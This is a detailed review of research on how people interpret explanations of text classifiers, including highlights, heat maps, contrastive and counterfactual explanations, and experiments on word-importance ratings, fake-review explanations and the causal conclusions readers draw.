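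The study fairly tests whether contrastive scores help people who already know the foil, because both words were on the screen. Outside an experiment, the system has to find out which foil the reader has in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) recommends letting users state it, as in "why did you do X instead of F?" The agents in that paper choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and are not language models. Its contrastive explanations were much shorter, and participants who saw them reported more trust, better understanding and more confidence that the system was correct. These are self-reports, and the paper also found that poor or overlong explanations could reduce trust.

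A system could also try to guess the foil. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) studies how people and language models infer an unstated foil. It cites a 2025 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which contrastive explanations helped users improve their own decisions, especially when the explanations addressed mistakes users were likely to make. A wrong guess would bring back the original problem, because the highlight would be an accurate answer to a question the reader had not asked.

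### Naming the question for generated text

For a long answer, even a reader who knows what went wrong may struggle to name a foil. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to explain 926 failures by small language models on four benchmarks covering instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and coding. For each failure, they looked for the first token that made the answer go wrong and a replacement that would have corrected it. The model also had to give the wrong token at least about 2.7 times the probability of the replacement.

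Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions, ranging from 17% on the agent tasks to 41% on the mathematics problems. The conditions were deliberately strict, and looser ones would have kept more cases. Still, many wrong answers don't depend on a single token, so it often doesn't help to ask why the model produced one token rather than another. Where a suitable pair existed, the scores were informative in some cases, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the method is "not universally applicable".

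In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) proposes that anyone who publishes such scores should specify the question the scores answer. The specification has five parts: the quantity the scores explain, what stays fixed, which piece of output is in question, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive a score. The first part could include a foil if the quantity is the difference between two outputs.

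In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, much of the credit for "noir" goes to the French words the model has just written, because they help predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive scores, "black" stands out. In a test on 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score and the question 25%. These scores measure only how much each token contributed to predicting the next one, but a reader could take them to mean that the question hardly mattered.

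Five technical parts are too many for most readers, but a system could put the question into an ordinary sentence. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a model to explain another model's answer by predicting whether removing certain tokens, such as "Hint: B" in a multiple-choice question, would change it, and what the new answer would be. The prediction can be wrong, but it makes a definite claim about whether the tokens were necessary, and anyone who can run the other model can check it by removing them.

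## What highlights omit and what readers ask for

Even if a system states which question a highlight answers, readers still have to guess how the model interpreted the marked words. Jacovi and colleagues examined this gap in 2022 by adapting Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour. They argue that people expect certain kinds of information from an explanation, and that when one kind is missing, they supply it themselves and may get it wrong.

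### Four parts of an explanation

Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made the software mistake a 20 km/h speed sign for a 50 km/h one, so the car was going too fast when it met a hidden bump, left the road and crashed. The analysis divides the story into four parts:

| Part | In the car accident |
|---|---|
| Causes of the representation | The sign, the camera and the debris |
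| Internal representation | The software treats the sign as a 50 km/h limit |
| External cause | The bump |
| Contrast case | With a clean camera, the software would have read the sign correctly |

The bump is an external cause because it affected the accident but not how the software read the sign. The contrast case can be imagined, as in the table, or real, such as a safe trip along the same road last week with a clean camera.

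A highlight shows which words affected the model's representation of the text, but not what the model represented them as. Highlights on text usually omit the contrast case too. A word has no obvious next value, unlike a pixel, which can be slightly brighter or darker, so readers have to decide for themselves what might have stood in its place. External causes, such as water damage to a robot, matter less here because they mostly concern things outside the model.

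### What "Mexican" meant to the model

Jacovi and colleagues apply this to a restaurant review, "Best Mexican I've ever had!", which a classifier labels positive with "Mexican" highlighted as the explanation. A reader will probably conclude that a different word could have changed the label, but the highlight doesn't show which word. A reader who thinks the model recognised a nationality might imagine "Best Indian I've ever had!", while one who thinks it recognised a type of food might imagine "Best fish I've ever had!"

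These readers will expect different behaviour on new reviews. Suppose each believes that whatever the model recognised in the word counts in a review's favour. A third possibility is that the model has simply learned to favour the word "Mexican", whatever it refers to. The table shows whether each theory predicts a boost to the positive score:

| New sentence | Mexican nationality | Mexican food | The word itself |
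|---|---|---|---|
| "Our Mexican waiter forgot the drinks." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Best tacos I've ever had!" | No | Yes | No |
| "Our waiter from Mexico forgot the drinks." | Yes | No | No |

Pronouns cause similar trouble. A reader who sees "she" highlighted may assume the model used it as a sign of gender, when the model used it for the person it refers to.

Other kinds of explanation omit different information. Some methods report which concepts a model detected, such as whiskers in a photo of a cat, but not where it detected them. Viewers will naturally assume the model was responding to the cat's whiskers, although it may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. A written explanation such as "because it has whiskers" omits the same information.

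Jacovi and colleagues recommend that an explanation cover what in the input led the model to represent something, what it represented, and how the outcome would have differed otherwise. This assumes that the model has a definite representation to report. They acknowledge that many neural networks have no symbolic representations, which makes it harder to say what a correct guess would be. A classifier might respond to "Mexican" partly as it does to nationalities and partly as it does to foods. The reader would then learn more from a few altered reviews with their labels than from either category.

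### A picture that further observations do not contradict

Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it gives the reader a coherent mental model, meaning a picture of the system that further observations do not contradict. They compare this to hiding a ball under a cup. Someone who believes the ball still exists will not be surprised by what they see when the cup is lifted. But if a reader thinks the classifier favours Mexican food, that belief is contradicted when "Best tacos I've ever had!" gets no boost.

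Unlike aligned faithfulness, coherence doesn't require an explanation to be accurate, although accuracy makes contradictions less likely. Jacovi and colleagues justify this looser standard on the grounds that an explanation probably can't be both completely faithful and readable, and that people routinely accept each other's explanations without any guarantee that they are correct. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) similarly holds that a mental model doesn't have to describe a system's internals if it captures the behaviour of interest.

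The standard can expose some of the misleading highlights described earlier without anyone having to look inside the model. In the review of the film about Iran, a reader who attributes the negative label to "disappointed" will be surprised when replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" makes the label positive.

However, a reader who misunderstands the classifier can also predict its output correctly. If the restaurant classifier favours only the word "Mexican", a reader who thinks it favours the nationality will still be right about the first two sentences in the table. Only the sentence about the waiter "from Mexico" reveals the error. If 1% of reviews would reveal it, a reader who checks 50 at random has a 61% chance of seeing none of those reviews, and would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

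Jacovi and colleagues accept this risk. They consider an explanation "correct enough" if a sufficient search finds no contradiction, and they leave society or regulators to decide how much searching is sufficient. They also see explanation as a process in which readers test their ideas on new examples and revise any ideas that fail. This makes the standard much more demanding, because readers who can write new reviews don't have to wait for a rare one to appear. But they still have to think of the right test, and a reader already confident in the nationality theory has little reason to try the example of the waiter from Mexico.

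Some evidence suggests that using a system can correct people's first impressions. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier study of an explanation technique that highlighted words. Users had a lower opinion of the system's performance after interacting with it. They realised that it didn't work as they had expected, and were especially disappointed that it ignored the overall context of the writing. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues studied how 24 people used interactive heat maps and other explanations to identify birds. Interaction helped participants find relevant information quickly and expand their understanding, but it created new difficulties. The researchers recommend choosing the opening view carefully and limiting the range of possible outputs.

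Some false beliefs about how a model works would survive any number of new examples. Two models could produce the same labels and highlights for every text, even if one selects the highlighted words before choosing a label and the other selects them afterwards. A reader who mistook one for the other would never see a contradiction. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the next label, but someone who disputes a decision because the model seems to have ignored a passage needs an explanation that is accurate as well as coherent.

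### What readers wanted to know about fake reviews

Jacovi and colleagues worked out how an imagined reader might understand each type of explanation, but did not test this on real readers. Two studies of fake-review detection show how real readers responded to highlights.

In *Do the Explanations Make Sense?* (2025), Shajalal, Atabuzzaman and colleagues asked 12 master's students to rate three product reviews from one star (fake) to five (genuine). All three were fake, but the students didn't know this. They then saw the words that had contributed most to the classifier's decision and rated the reviews again. Of the 36 ratings, 24 stayed the same, five moved in the right direction and seven in the wrong direction. These figures give no sign that the highlights helped, but with so few students and no comparison group, they can't show that the highlights did harm.

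Several students said they had judged the reviews by their structure, tone or repetition. "To me, it's not the singular words," one explained. Two students gave the highlights only two or three out of ten for how much sense they made.

Two others drew opposite conclusions from adjectives. One thought a review with more adjectives was more likely to be genuine. The other lowered a rating from five stars to two after seeing words such as "excellent", "amazing" and "great" in the explanation. We would expect this kind of disagreement from Jacovi and colleagues' analysis, since highlighting "amazing" doesn't show what the model used the word as a sign of.

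Naveed and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, developed a written alternative. They first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted contradictions, excessive detail and repeated urging to buy. Few of these cues depend on a single word, and some can suggest either a real or a fake review. One interviewee took repeated words as a sign of real excitement but found too much positivity suspicious.

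The researchers turned these cues into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified reviews and explained its classifications. The 166 participants in the main study saw six reviews, each with a written explanation and a version with highlighted words, and spent at least two minutes on each. They compared the two explanations on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (writing much better). On average, they preferred writing on all six qualities, with mean ratings from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. The ratings mostly reflect one general preference, because several of the qualities were almost impossible to separate statistically (satisfaction and understandability, for instance, had a correlation of 0.99).

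Most participants criticised the highlighting in their comments. They said it was hard to follow, seemed arbitrary, and marked words without showing why they mattered. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Others wanted fewer highlights, or a few highlights with short written reasons. A small number liked highlighting because it was quick to take in, and some found the written explanations too long.

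The request for notes fits Jacovi and colleagues' analysis, because a note could supply the missing representation. In one review, for example, the reviewer claims to have used a pair of gloves for "a couple of months" and later admits to not having used them yet. The written explanation pointed out the contradiction. A highlight could have marked both passages, but readers would have had to notice the conflict themselves.

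### Why the comparison favoured writing

The study doesn't show how much of the preference came from the format. The highlights explained decisions by the classifier from the 2025 study, while the written explanations accompanied ChatGPT's own verdicts, so participants were comparing explanations of two different models. The highlighted reviews also appeared without capital letters or most of their punctuation. One written explanation cited awkward punctuation as a warning sign, which nobody could have seen in the highlighted version.

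The written explanations also had an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers based them on cues that people already use and told ChatGPT to make them convincing and trustworthy. They did not try to reproduce the classifier's internal logic or measure whether the explanations matched it. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a persuasive explanation may have little connection to what the model did.

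One of their examples shows how a fluent reason can be wrong. The researchers asked participants to imagine choosing an e-book from the Kindle Store. The review was a rambling, repetitive story, and ChatGPT correctly called it fake. But in its explanation, ChatGPT also faulted the review for not mentioning the screen, page turns or battery life, which are features of a Kindle device, not a book. A highlight can also mislead, but it can't contain this mistake because it doesn't state a reason.

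Jacovi and colleagues' standard would require a further test, because the preference ratings don't measure whether readers can predict the classifier's verdicts. A reader of the written explanations might conclude that the classifier treats contradictions as a sign of a fake review. To check this, a researcher could remove the contradiction from the glove review and see whether the reader correctly predicts the new verdict.

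### Liking an explanation and understanding it

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical training in AI about explanations for four tasks, including predicting diabetes risk and identifying birds. They report that all the participants intuitively understood displays of which features were important, and many chose these displays as useful. Yet some assumed that the features important to the prediction were also causes in the real world. One participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in a diabetes prediction, and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day.

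Some participants also confused highlighting for features that were important to a prediction with highlighting for features that would have to change to produce a different one. The interviews show that someone can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it. Because they used bar charts and images, they don't show how often people make the same mistakes with text.

People's stated preferences can also conflict with their performance. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) tested several ways of highlighting text for people matching documents. Most participants in every group called the highlights helpful, but judging by accuracy, those from SHAP and BERTSum (a summarisation tool) did not seem to help. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* cites a study in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions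 even when the words were chosen at random.

Requests for reasons are still useful evidence of which gaps readers notice, but they reveal less about the gaps readers fill without noticing. Somebody who is sure that "Mexican" meant a type of food won't ask for a note about it. Schuff and colleagues invited comments in their study of how important highlighted words seem. Comments can reveal some of these assumptions, but only the ones readers are aware of. A better test of a note beside "Mexican" would be to show it to half of the readers, then ask everyone how the model would respond to the waiter from Mexico.

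## Rating experiments on how important highlighted words seem

A note explaining how the model interpreted a word helps only if readers have first noticed how strongly the display marks that word. In three experiments from 2022, Schuff and colleagues found that people's judgements of a word's importance closely followed the colours, but also depended on factors unrelated to the colours, such as the length of the word.

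### Random colours on real reviews

In the main experiment, 50 crowd workers each read 150 short sentences from English online reviews. The words had red backgrounds, and a deeper red was supposed to mean that the word had more influence on an AI model that judged sentiment. For each sentence, the workers rated how important they thought one word was to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). In "Great Service, Thanks Don.", for example, they might rate "Don". This produced 7,500 ratings.

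A program gave each word a random strength of red instead of using a model's scores, and it chose new strengths for each participant. Real scores would have made the results hard to interpret, because a sentiment classifier tends to give high scores to words like "wonderful". If people rated "wonderful" highly, nobody could tell whether they were responding to the colour or to the word. With random colours, "wonderful" is as likely to be pale as "the". Schuff and colleagues add that random colours are a reasonable test because a real model's reasoning may not make sense to people either. The drawback is that participants saw many heat maps that no working classifier would produce, which may have made them more willing to ignore the colours.

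This experiment has no correct ratings, since no rule makes a medium red a 4 rather than a 5. The researchers therefore looked for factors that influenced the ratings but should not have. If people consistently rate the longer of two equally red words higher, word length has affected their judgement.

Participants rate how much a word seemed to matter, but not how, so two people might both give a word a 6 even though one thinks it was necessary for the label and the other thinks it was sufficient. Testing these causal conclusions takes a different kind of experiment. The displays were graded heat maps, and some of the effects below depend on comparing shades, which a yes-or-no highlight doesn't have.

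### Separating colour from other influences

Random colours stop colour and word length from going together, but each rating still reflects many influences at once. Schuff and colleagues separated them with a statistical model that adds up a contribution from each:

perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

Each f is a curve fitted to the data. The fitting procedure flattens a curve unless the ratings provide good evidence of a slope. The model also includes interactions between pairs of influences, in case word length matters more for some colours than for others. The participant term gives each person their own general rating level and sensitivity to colour, so somebody who rates everything highly doesn't distort the other estimates. Participants differed clearly in both respects, so the same shade of red can suggest different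 amounts of importance to different people.

The sum is a position on a continuous scale. Six cut-off points divide the scale into the seven possible ratings. In the main experiment, these points were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. A position below −1 corresponds to a rating of 1, one between −1 and 1.31 to a rating of 2, and so on. This avoids assuming that the step from 1 to 2 means as much to people as the step from 6 to 7.

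### What raised the ratings besides colour

Colour had by far the largest effect, and except among the very deepest reds, more colour meant a higher rating. But people rated words of the same colour higher when:

- the word was longer, up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell again
- the sentence was shorter
- the word itself expressed a strong opinion, especially a negative or clearly positive one
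- the sentence came later in the experiment
- fewer words in the sentence had a deeper colour.

The most likely reason longer words got higher ratings is that the background fills a box as wide as the word, so a longer word shows more red. This doesn't explain why ratings fell again for very long words, and Schuff and colleagues don't offer a reason. They think ratings rose over time because people gave lower ratings at first to leave room for more extreme cases.

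The last effect in the list suggests that people compare shades within a sentence instead of judging each one on a fixed scale. Participants' comments support this. One counted four shades in "Absolutely amazing job!" and gave a rating of 3 because "Absolutely" seemed the third darkest. Comparison might also explain why longer sentences lowered ratings. Longer sentences show a wider range of shades, which Schuff and colleagues suggest makes readers less willing to treat any particular red as the maximum.

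These results don't show how much each influence matters in practice. With over 7,000 ratings, even a small effect can be statistically significant, and Schuff and colleagues plot the effects on the continuous scale, not in rating points. We can convert some figures from their second experiment, which used German sentences. Writing a word entirely in capitals raised its position on that scale by 1.91, and an initial capital raised it by 0.41. On that experiment's cut-off points, a lower-case word at position 3.0 corresponds to a rating of 4. Full capitals would move it to 4.91, a rating of 5, while an initial capital would move it to 3.41, still a rating of 4. The larger of these effects is therefore about one rating point and the smaller about a quarter of a point, though the estimate for full capitals is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.96.

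### Answering from one's own judgement

Readers' ideas about causes have more to do with the effect of opinion words than with the effect of word length. People judging a review naturally look for words like "horrible", and participants seem to have assumed that the model did the same. Schuff and colleagues describe this as attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question (here, what mattered to the model) with an easier one (what would matter to them).

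Some participants described doing this. One gave the full stop in "Room was amazing." a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they couldn't see why a full stop should matter. In the German experiment, where the model was supposedly checking facts, a participant gave a punctuation mark a 2 and said the AI had rated it too highly. Another gave a quotation mark a 1 because it was only a grammatical sign and, in their opinion, hardly relevant to an AI.

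These comments complicate the conclusion that people misread the display. The first two participants understood that the colour marked the punctuation as important, but either didn't believe it or rated how important they thought the punctuation ought to be. A low rating can therefore mean that somebody didn't take in the colour, or that they did and disagreed. The statistical model can't separate these cases. The difference matters to designers because stronger colours might help people who didn't take in the colour, but would do little for people who disagreed with it.

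Not everyone substituted their own judgement. One participant gave "it" a 7 in a sentence containing "took care of it", although they thought the word was meaningless outside the phrase. They had noticed that the spaces between words had no colour and concluded that the AI must be judging "it" by itself. They based their theory of the model on a detail of the display that the designers probably never meant as information.

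### German sentences and real scores

The German experiment collected 3,750 ratings from 25 participants. Word length, sentence length and order of presentation again affected ratings, but some of the effects had different shapes. Ratings stopped rising about halfway through the experiment. The effect of word length levelled off at around 15 letters instead of reversing after eight, possibly because German words are longer on average.

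A colour's position among the other colours in its sentence had no detectable effect this time. Capital letters, the word's place in the sentence and its grammatical role were new influences. People gave especially high ratings to numbers and to expressions of time, such as "today". A number was rated 1.39 higher on the continuous scale than a punctuation mark of the same colour, a difference of roughly one rating point. This fits the idea that participants drew on their own sense of what the task required, since a person checking facts would look at dates and numbers first.

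In the third experiment, Schuff and colleagues returned to English reviews and replaced the random colours with ones based on scores from a real sentiment classifier. They calculated the scores with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slope of the output along a path from a blank input to the actual text. Sixty new participants gave 9,000 ratings, a third of them on ordinary heat maps. On those heat maps, word length and the ranking of colours within the sentence again affected ratings, and so did how common the word was. Sentence length and order of presentation had no significant effect, and the effect of the word's own sentiment was just short of significance (p = 0.063).

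The undetected effects may still exist, since each kind of display received only about 3,000 ratings. Colours based on real scores, unlike random colours, also make it harder to separate the colour's effect on participants from the word's, because a classifier may give opinion words deep colours.

### Corrected colours and bar charts

The other two-thirds of the ratings tested possible remedies. One was to adjust the colours in advance, making a word paler if people were likely to overrate it and redder if they were likely to underrate it. Schuff and colleagues predicted these errors with the statistical model from their main experiment. Let u(s, x) be the importance that model predicts for a word with colour strength s in context x, where the context includes the length of the word and of the sentence. They compared it with the importance predicted for the same colour in a neutral reference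 context:

b = u(s, x) − u(s, x_ref)

If b is positive, people are likely to overrate the word. A program then adjusts the colours one word at a time, going through the sentence repeatedly because changing one word's colour changes how the others rank. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", the program made "thanks" paler and everything else redder. For "I remain unhappy.", it removed 84.3% of the predicted error.

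For the reference context, the researchers drew 10,001 random contexts and took the one with the median prediction. It was a word of 24.6 letters in a sentence of 4.1 words, at position 129.7 in the sequence. They regard the choice as arbitrary but harmless. However, they had dropped all words of 20 or more letters before fitting the model, so it had no data on words this long.

The other remedy replaced the colours with a bar chart. Each bar had the same amount of space regardless of its word's length, and the top and bottom of that space gave readers a fixed scale.

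This table gives the p-value for each influence under each display. A value below 0.05 counts as a detected effect, so a successful remedy would turn a low number into a high one:

| Influence on ratings | Ordinary heat map | Corrected colours | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | <0.0001 | 0.021 | 0.38 |
| Order of presentation | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.025 |
| Sentence length | 0.23 | <0.0001 | 0.90 |
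| The word's own sentiment | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.051 |
| Rank of the colour or bar in its sentence | 0.0002 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| How common the word is | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Place in the sentence | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| Capital letters | 0.43 | 0.025 | 0.45 |

The bars removed the effect of word length. This supports the visual explanation, because longer words no longer took up more coloured space. But people still judged bars by comparing them with their neighbours, although the fixed scale should have made this unnecessary and Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to help.

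Corrected colours did much worse. The ordinary heat map had no significant order effect in this experiment, so there was little to correct, though Schuff and colleagues count the flat curve for order with corrected colours as a success. Word length still affected ratings, in a different pattern that the researchers call equally distorting, and three influences that were not significant with the ordinary heat map became significant. The method may have failed partly because it corrected for errors measured with random colours in a different group of people. It also raised ratings overall by 1.11 on the continuous scale, or most of a rating point, while bars lowered them by 0.60.

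Of the two remedies, bars look like the better way to reduce distortion in how important words seem, but people may not want to use them. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, had five medical experts classify 200 research abstracts each, with some displays marking words according to the model's attention weights. These weights show how much the model draws on each token as it processes a text, and researchers dispute whether they explain its decisions. The experts rated the marked words low for helpfulness in every format, and lower with bars than with background colour. For systematic reviews, the averages were 1.75 out of 5 for bars and 2.58 for background colour. The experts also found bars the most frustrating format. The study's bars ran horizontally under each word, unlike Schuff and colleagues' vertical ones, and five experts is a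 very small sample.

The format of a display affects judgements in other settings too. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) reports a similar effect on how well people think a heat map matches the object in an image. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports an experiment on news bias in which readers shown highlights perceived more bias in statements than readers shown no indicator, while readers shown a bar perceived less. Neither experiment measured which words people thought had mattered to a model.

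### When neighbouring words change a rating

If people judge a word's colour by comparing it with others, the words on either side should matter most. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using the same rating question, 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a model that supposedly separated facts from non-facts. They analysed answers from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real language model.

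The researchers counted neighbouring words as part of the same phrase only if they formed a small grammatical unit and appeared together unusually often in Wikipedia. In "headquartered in New York since its IPO", for example, "York" is in the same phrase as its left neighbour, "New", but not its right neighbour, "since".

When the colours were random and the rated word had a medium colour, a left neighbour in the same phrase pulled the word's rating towards the neighbour's importance. A deep red "New" would make a medium red "York" seem more important, and a pale "New" would make it seem less important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so the same "York" would seem less important next to a deep red "since". Psychologists call the first effect assimilation and the second contrast.

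Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people take in a familiar phrase as a whole, so that the importance of one part carries over to the other, but compare unrelated words one by one. They took this idea from earlier research on social judgement and did not test it themselves.

The results with real scores were different:

| Neighbour | Random colours | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Pulls (p = 0.038) | No clear effect |
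| Right, same phrase | No clear effect | Pulls if the rated word is pale, pushes if it is medium (p = 0.01) |
| Left, unrelated | Pushes (p = 0.002) | No clear effect |
| Right, unrelated | Pushes (p = 0.049) | No clear effect (p = 0.06) |

Both experiments found that left and right neighbours had different effects and that it mattered whether the words formed a phrase. But the left neighbour pulled ratings in the random-colour experiment, while the right neighbour did in the SHAP experiment. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because SHAP scores for neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random colours do not. The second experiment also had fewer participants. Some of the random-colour results are fragile as well. When the researchers used a different measure of how often words appear together, the p-value for the pull from the left rose from 0.038 to 0.082. Neighbours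 probably affect ratings, but designers can't yet predict which neighbour will pull and which will push.

Readers aren't necessarily wrong to let one word in a phrase affect how important they think another is. If the model responds to "New York" as a unit, how a scoring method divides the importance between the two words may mean very little. A reader who lets "New" influence their view of "York" may then be closer to the truth than one who takes each score separately. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words at all. Giving the whole phrase one colour would at least save readers from combining two.

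### Which effects keep coming back

The 2023 experiments also repeated most of the earlier tests, so there are now five sets of ratings on ordinary heat maps. "Yes" in this table means a statistically significant effect, and a dash means that the researchers reported no test:

| Influence on ratings | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, real scores | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, real scores |
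|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of presentation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rank of the colour in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The word's own sentiment | Yes | – | No | – | – |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes | No | No |
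| Place in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Only word length had an effect every time. Jacovi and colleagues write that capital letters also had an effect with both kinds of colour, but in their detailed results for SHAP scores, the p-value for capital letters is 0.71.

Grammatical role affected ratings in all three sets where the model was supposedly checking facts, but in neither of the sets where it was supposedly judging sentiment. If the task caused this difference, it is further evidence that people rate words partly by what they themselves would look for. But the difference may instead come from the texts, since the fact-checking sentences were longer than the reviews and came from other sources.

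The same five researchers ran all of these experiments, with paid online participants and nearly the same question each time. No other team appears to have repeated them directly. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* used a far larger group, 800 crowd workers, but compared seven scoring methods and did not examine what distorts people's reading of a given score. An independent repetition would be most useful if it also asked participants what they thought the colours meant and whether they believed them. Their answers would separate people who misread a heat map from people who disagree with it.

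## Experiments on the causal conclusions readers draw

An experimenter who wants to know what readers think would have happened without a highlighted word has to ask about a specific change. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), 200 people saw explanations of a model that predicts a health risk from measurements such as glucose. They then judged assertions about the model, some about information given in the explanation and others about information missing from it. One assertion was that raising a person's glucose to 135, with everything else unchanged, would change the prediction from low risk to high.

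An experimenter could test a highlight on "refund" in the same way, by asking readers whether the label would change without the word, whether the word alone would have been enough, and which other label it ruled out. Researchers have more often studied what people recommend, predict or edit after seeing an explanation. These responses give some evidence of the causal conclusions people draw, but they rarely show whether people took a word to be necessary, sufficient or contrastive.

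### Advice for a friend who wants a raise

Tešić and Hahn tested whether explaining an AI system's prediction changes what people believe about causes in the world. In their first experiment, 93 people imagined a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Some had no obvious connection with salary, such as owning an office plant. Others looked more like results of being well paid, such as renting a penthouse.

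A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. Another 31 people learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual explanation for every factor. The explanation for the office plant was that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned one.

Participants answered separate questions about prediction and causation. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated whether they would expect employees with an office plant to earn more, and then whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of earning more. The two ratings should differ for the penthouse, for example.

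Learning about the system's prediction raised people's expectations (p = 0.03), and the explanations had no detectable further effect (p = 0.36). The prediction alone did not detectably change people's willingness to recommend an action (p = 0.74), but seeing the explanations increased it (p < 0.001). This increase was clear for every type of factor except education and employment sector, which people already considered worth acting on. The effect was small, with a person's group accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.03). Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment too small to measure such an effect reliably.

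The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave about half of them a note warning them that AI systems learn correlations, and that neither the factors nor the explanations necessarily showed what causes a higher salary. Without the note, the explanations again made people more willing to recommend action. People who saw the explanations with the note were less willing than those who saw them without it (p = 0.01), and about as willing as people who saw only the prediction.

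Even with the note, people who saw the explanations were more willing to recommend action than people who had heard nothing about AI (p = 0.002 against the control group that had a similar note). In this larger experiment, the prediction alone raised willingness. A warning beside an explanation may therefore remove the explanation's added effect but not the effect of the prediction itself.

People can also recommend an action without believing that it works. Tom had asked for help, and participants were told in some questions to assume he had the time and money, so somebody who thought an office plant had a 5% chance of helping might reasonably have suggested one.

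These explanations were sentences, and the results may not apply to highlights. A counterfactual sentence describes a change and its result, so it already looks like advice. A highlight on "penthouse" describes neither, which should make people slower to act on it. But a highlight also has no reminder that it concerns a prediction, whereas the sentence mentions that the AI system would have predicted something else.

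### Causal claims in published papers

Researchers can make similar mistakes. In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey list three causal statements about attribution scores that they say have appeared in published applied papers. They don't cite those papers alongside the list, so readers can't tell from it how common the statements are. The first statement, that a feature caused the prediction, can be fair for a deletion score, as argued in the opening section, but the other two are harder to defend.

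One mistaken conclusion is that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. Suppose a model adds 2 points to a flat's predicted value for each room, and the explanation method compares a five-room flat with a one-room flat. The score for rooms is 2 × (5 − 1) = 8, but a sixth room would add only 2 points.

Words have no units, so the equivalent mistake is to read a word's score as the drop in the model's output that deleting it would cause. In the earlier message "refund charged", for example, "refund" has a Shapley value of 0.5 for the label Billing, but deleting it leaves the label unchanged. In "refund charged late", its value is only 0.67, even though deleting it changes the label.

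The other statement, that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", is a claim about the world, like the beliefs that Tešić and Hahn measured. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports a related problem from a trial run with LIME and SHAP explanations. Participants tended to read their own understanding of labels such as "crime rate" into an explanation instead of using the information it gave.

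### Predicting the model's answer to an altered text

A reader who has drawn the right conclusions about a model should be able to predict what it will do. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) used people's predictions to compare counterfactual and causal explanations. Its 127 participants learned about an app that judges whether drivers are over the alcohol limit. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been within the limit if he had drunk three units of alcohol instead of five. Others read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he had drunk five units. The rest read only that he was over the limit.

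Later, the participants predicted the app's decisions about other people without seeing explanations. Counterfactual explanations had led to better predictions than bare descriptions, but not better than "because" explanations, even though the counterfactual wording is more definite and people trusted it more and found it more satisfying. Warren and colleagues note that a cause cited after "because" may be necessary or merely sufficient, whereas people who imagine a different outcome tend to undo a necessary cause.

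Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran similar tests on text. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model judged the sentiment of film reviews, and the other classified people's incomes from a table of facts about them. Each participant predicted the same cases before and after seeing explanations. The models were wrong in half the cases, so participants could not reliably predict the outputs just by working out the correct label.

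In one test, participants studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's output on new inputs from memory. In the other, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an altered version, which is close to judging whether the altered words were necessary for the original output.

The explanations differed in the claims they made. LIME listed five words with weights. Anchor gave a rule, usually a few words that make the same output very likely while they stay in the text, which is a claim about sufficiency. The decision-boundary method showed a series of edits that ended in a different label, and the prototype method showed a similar example from the training data. A composite combined all four. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with both tests combined:

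| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 |
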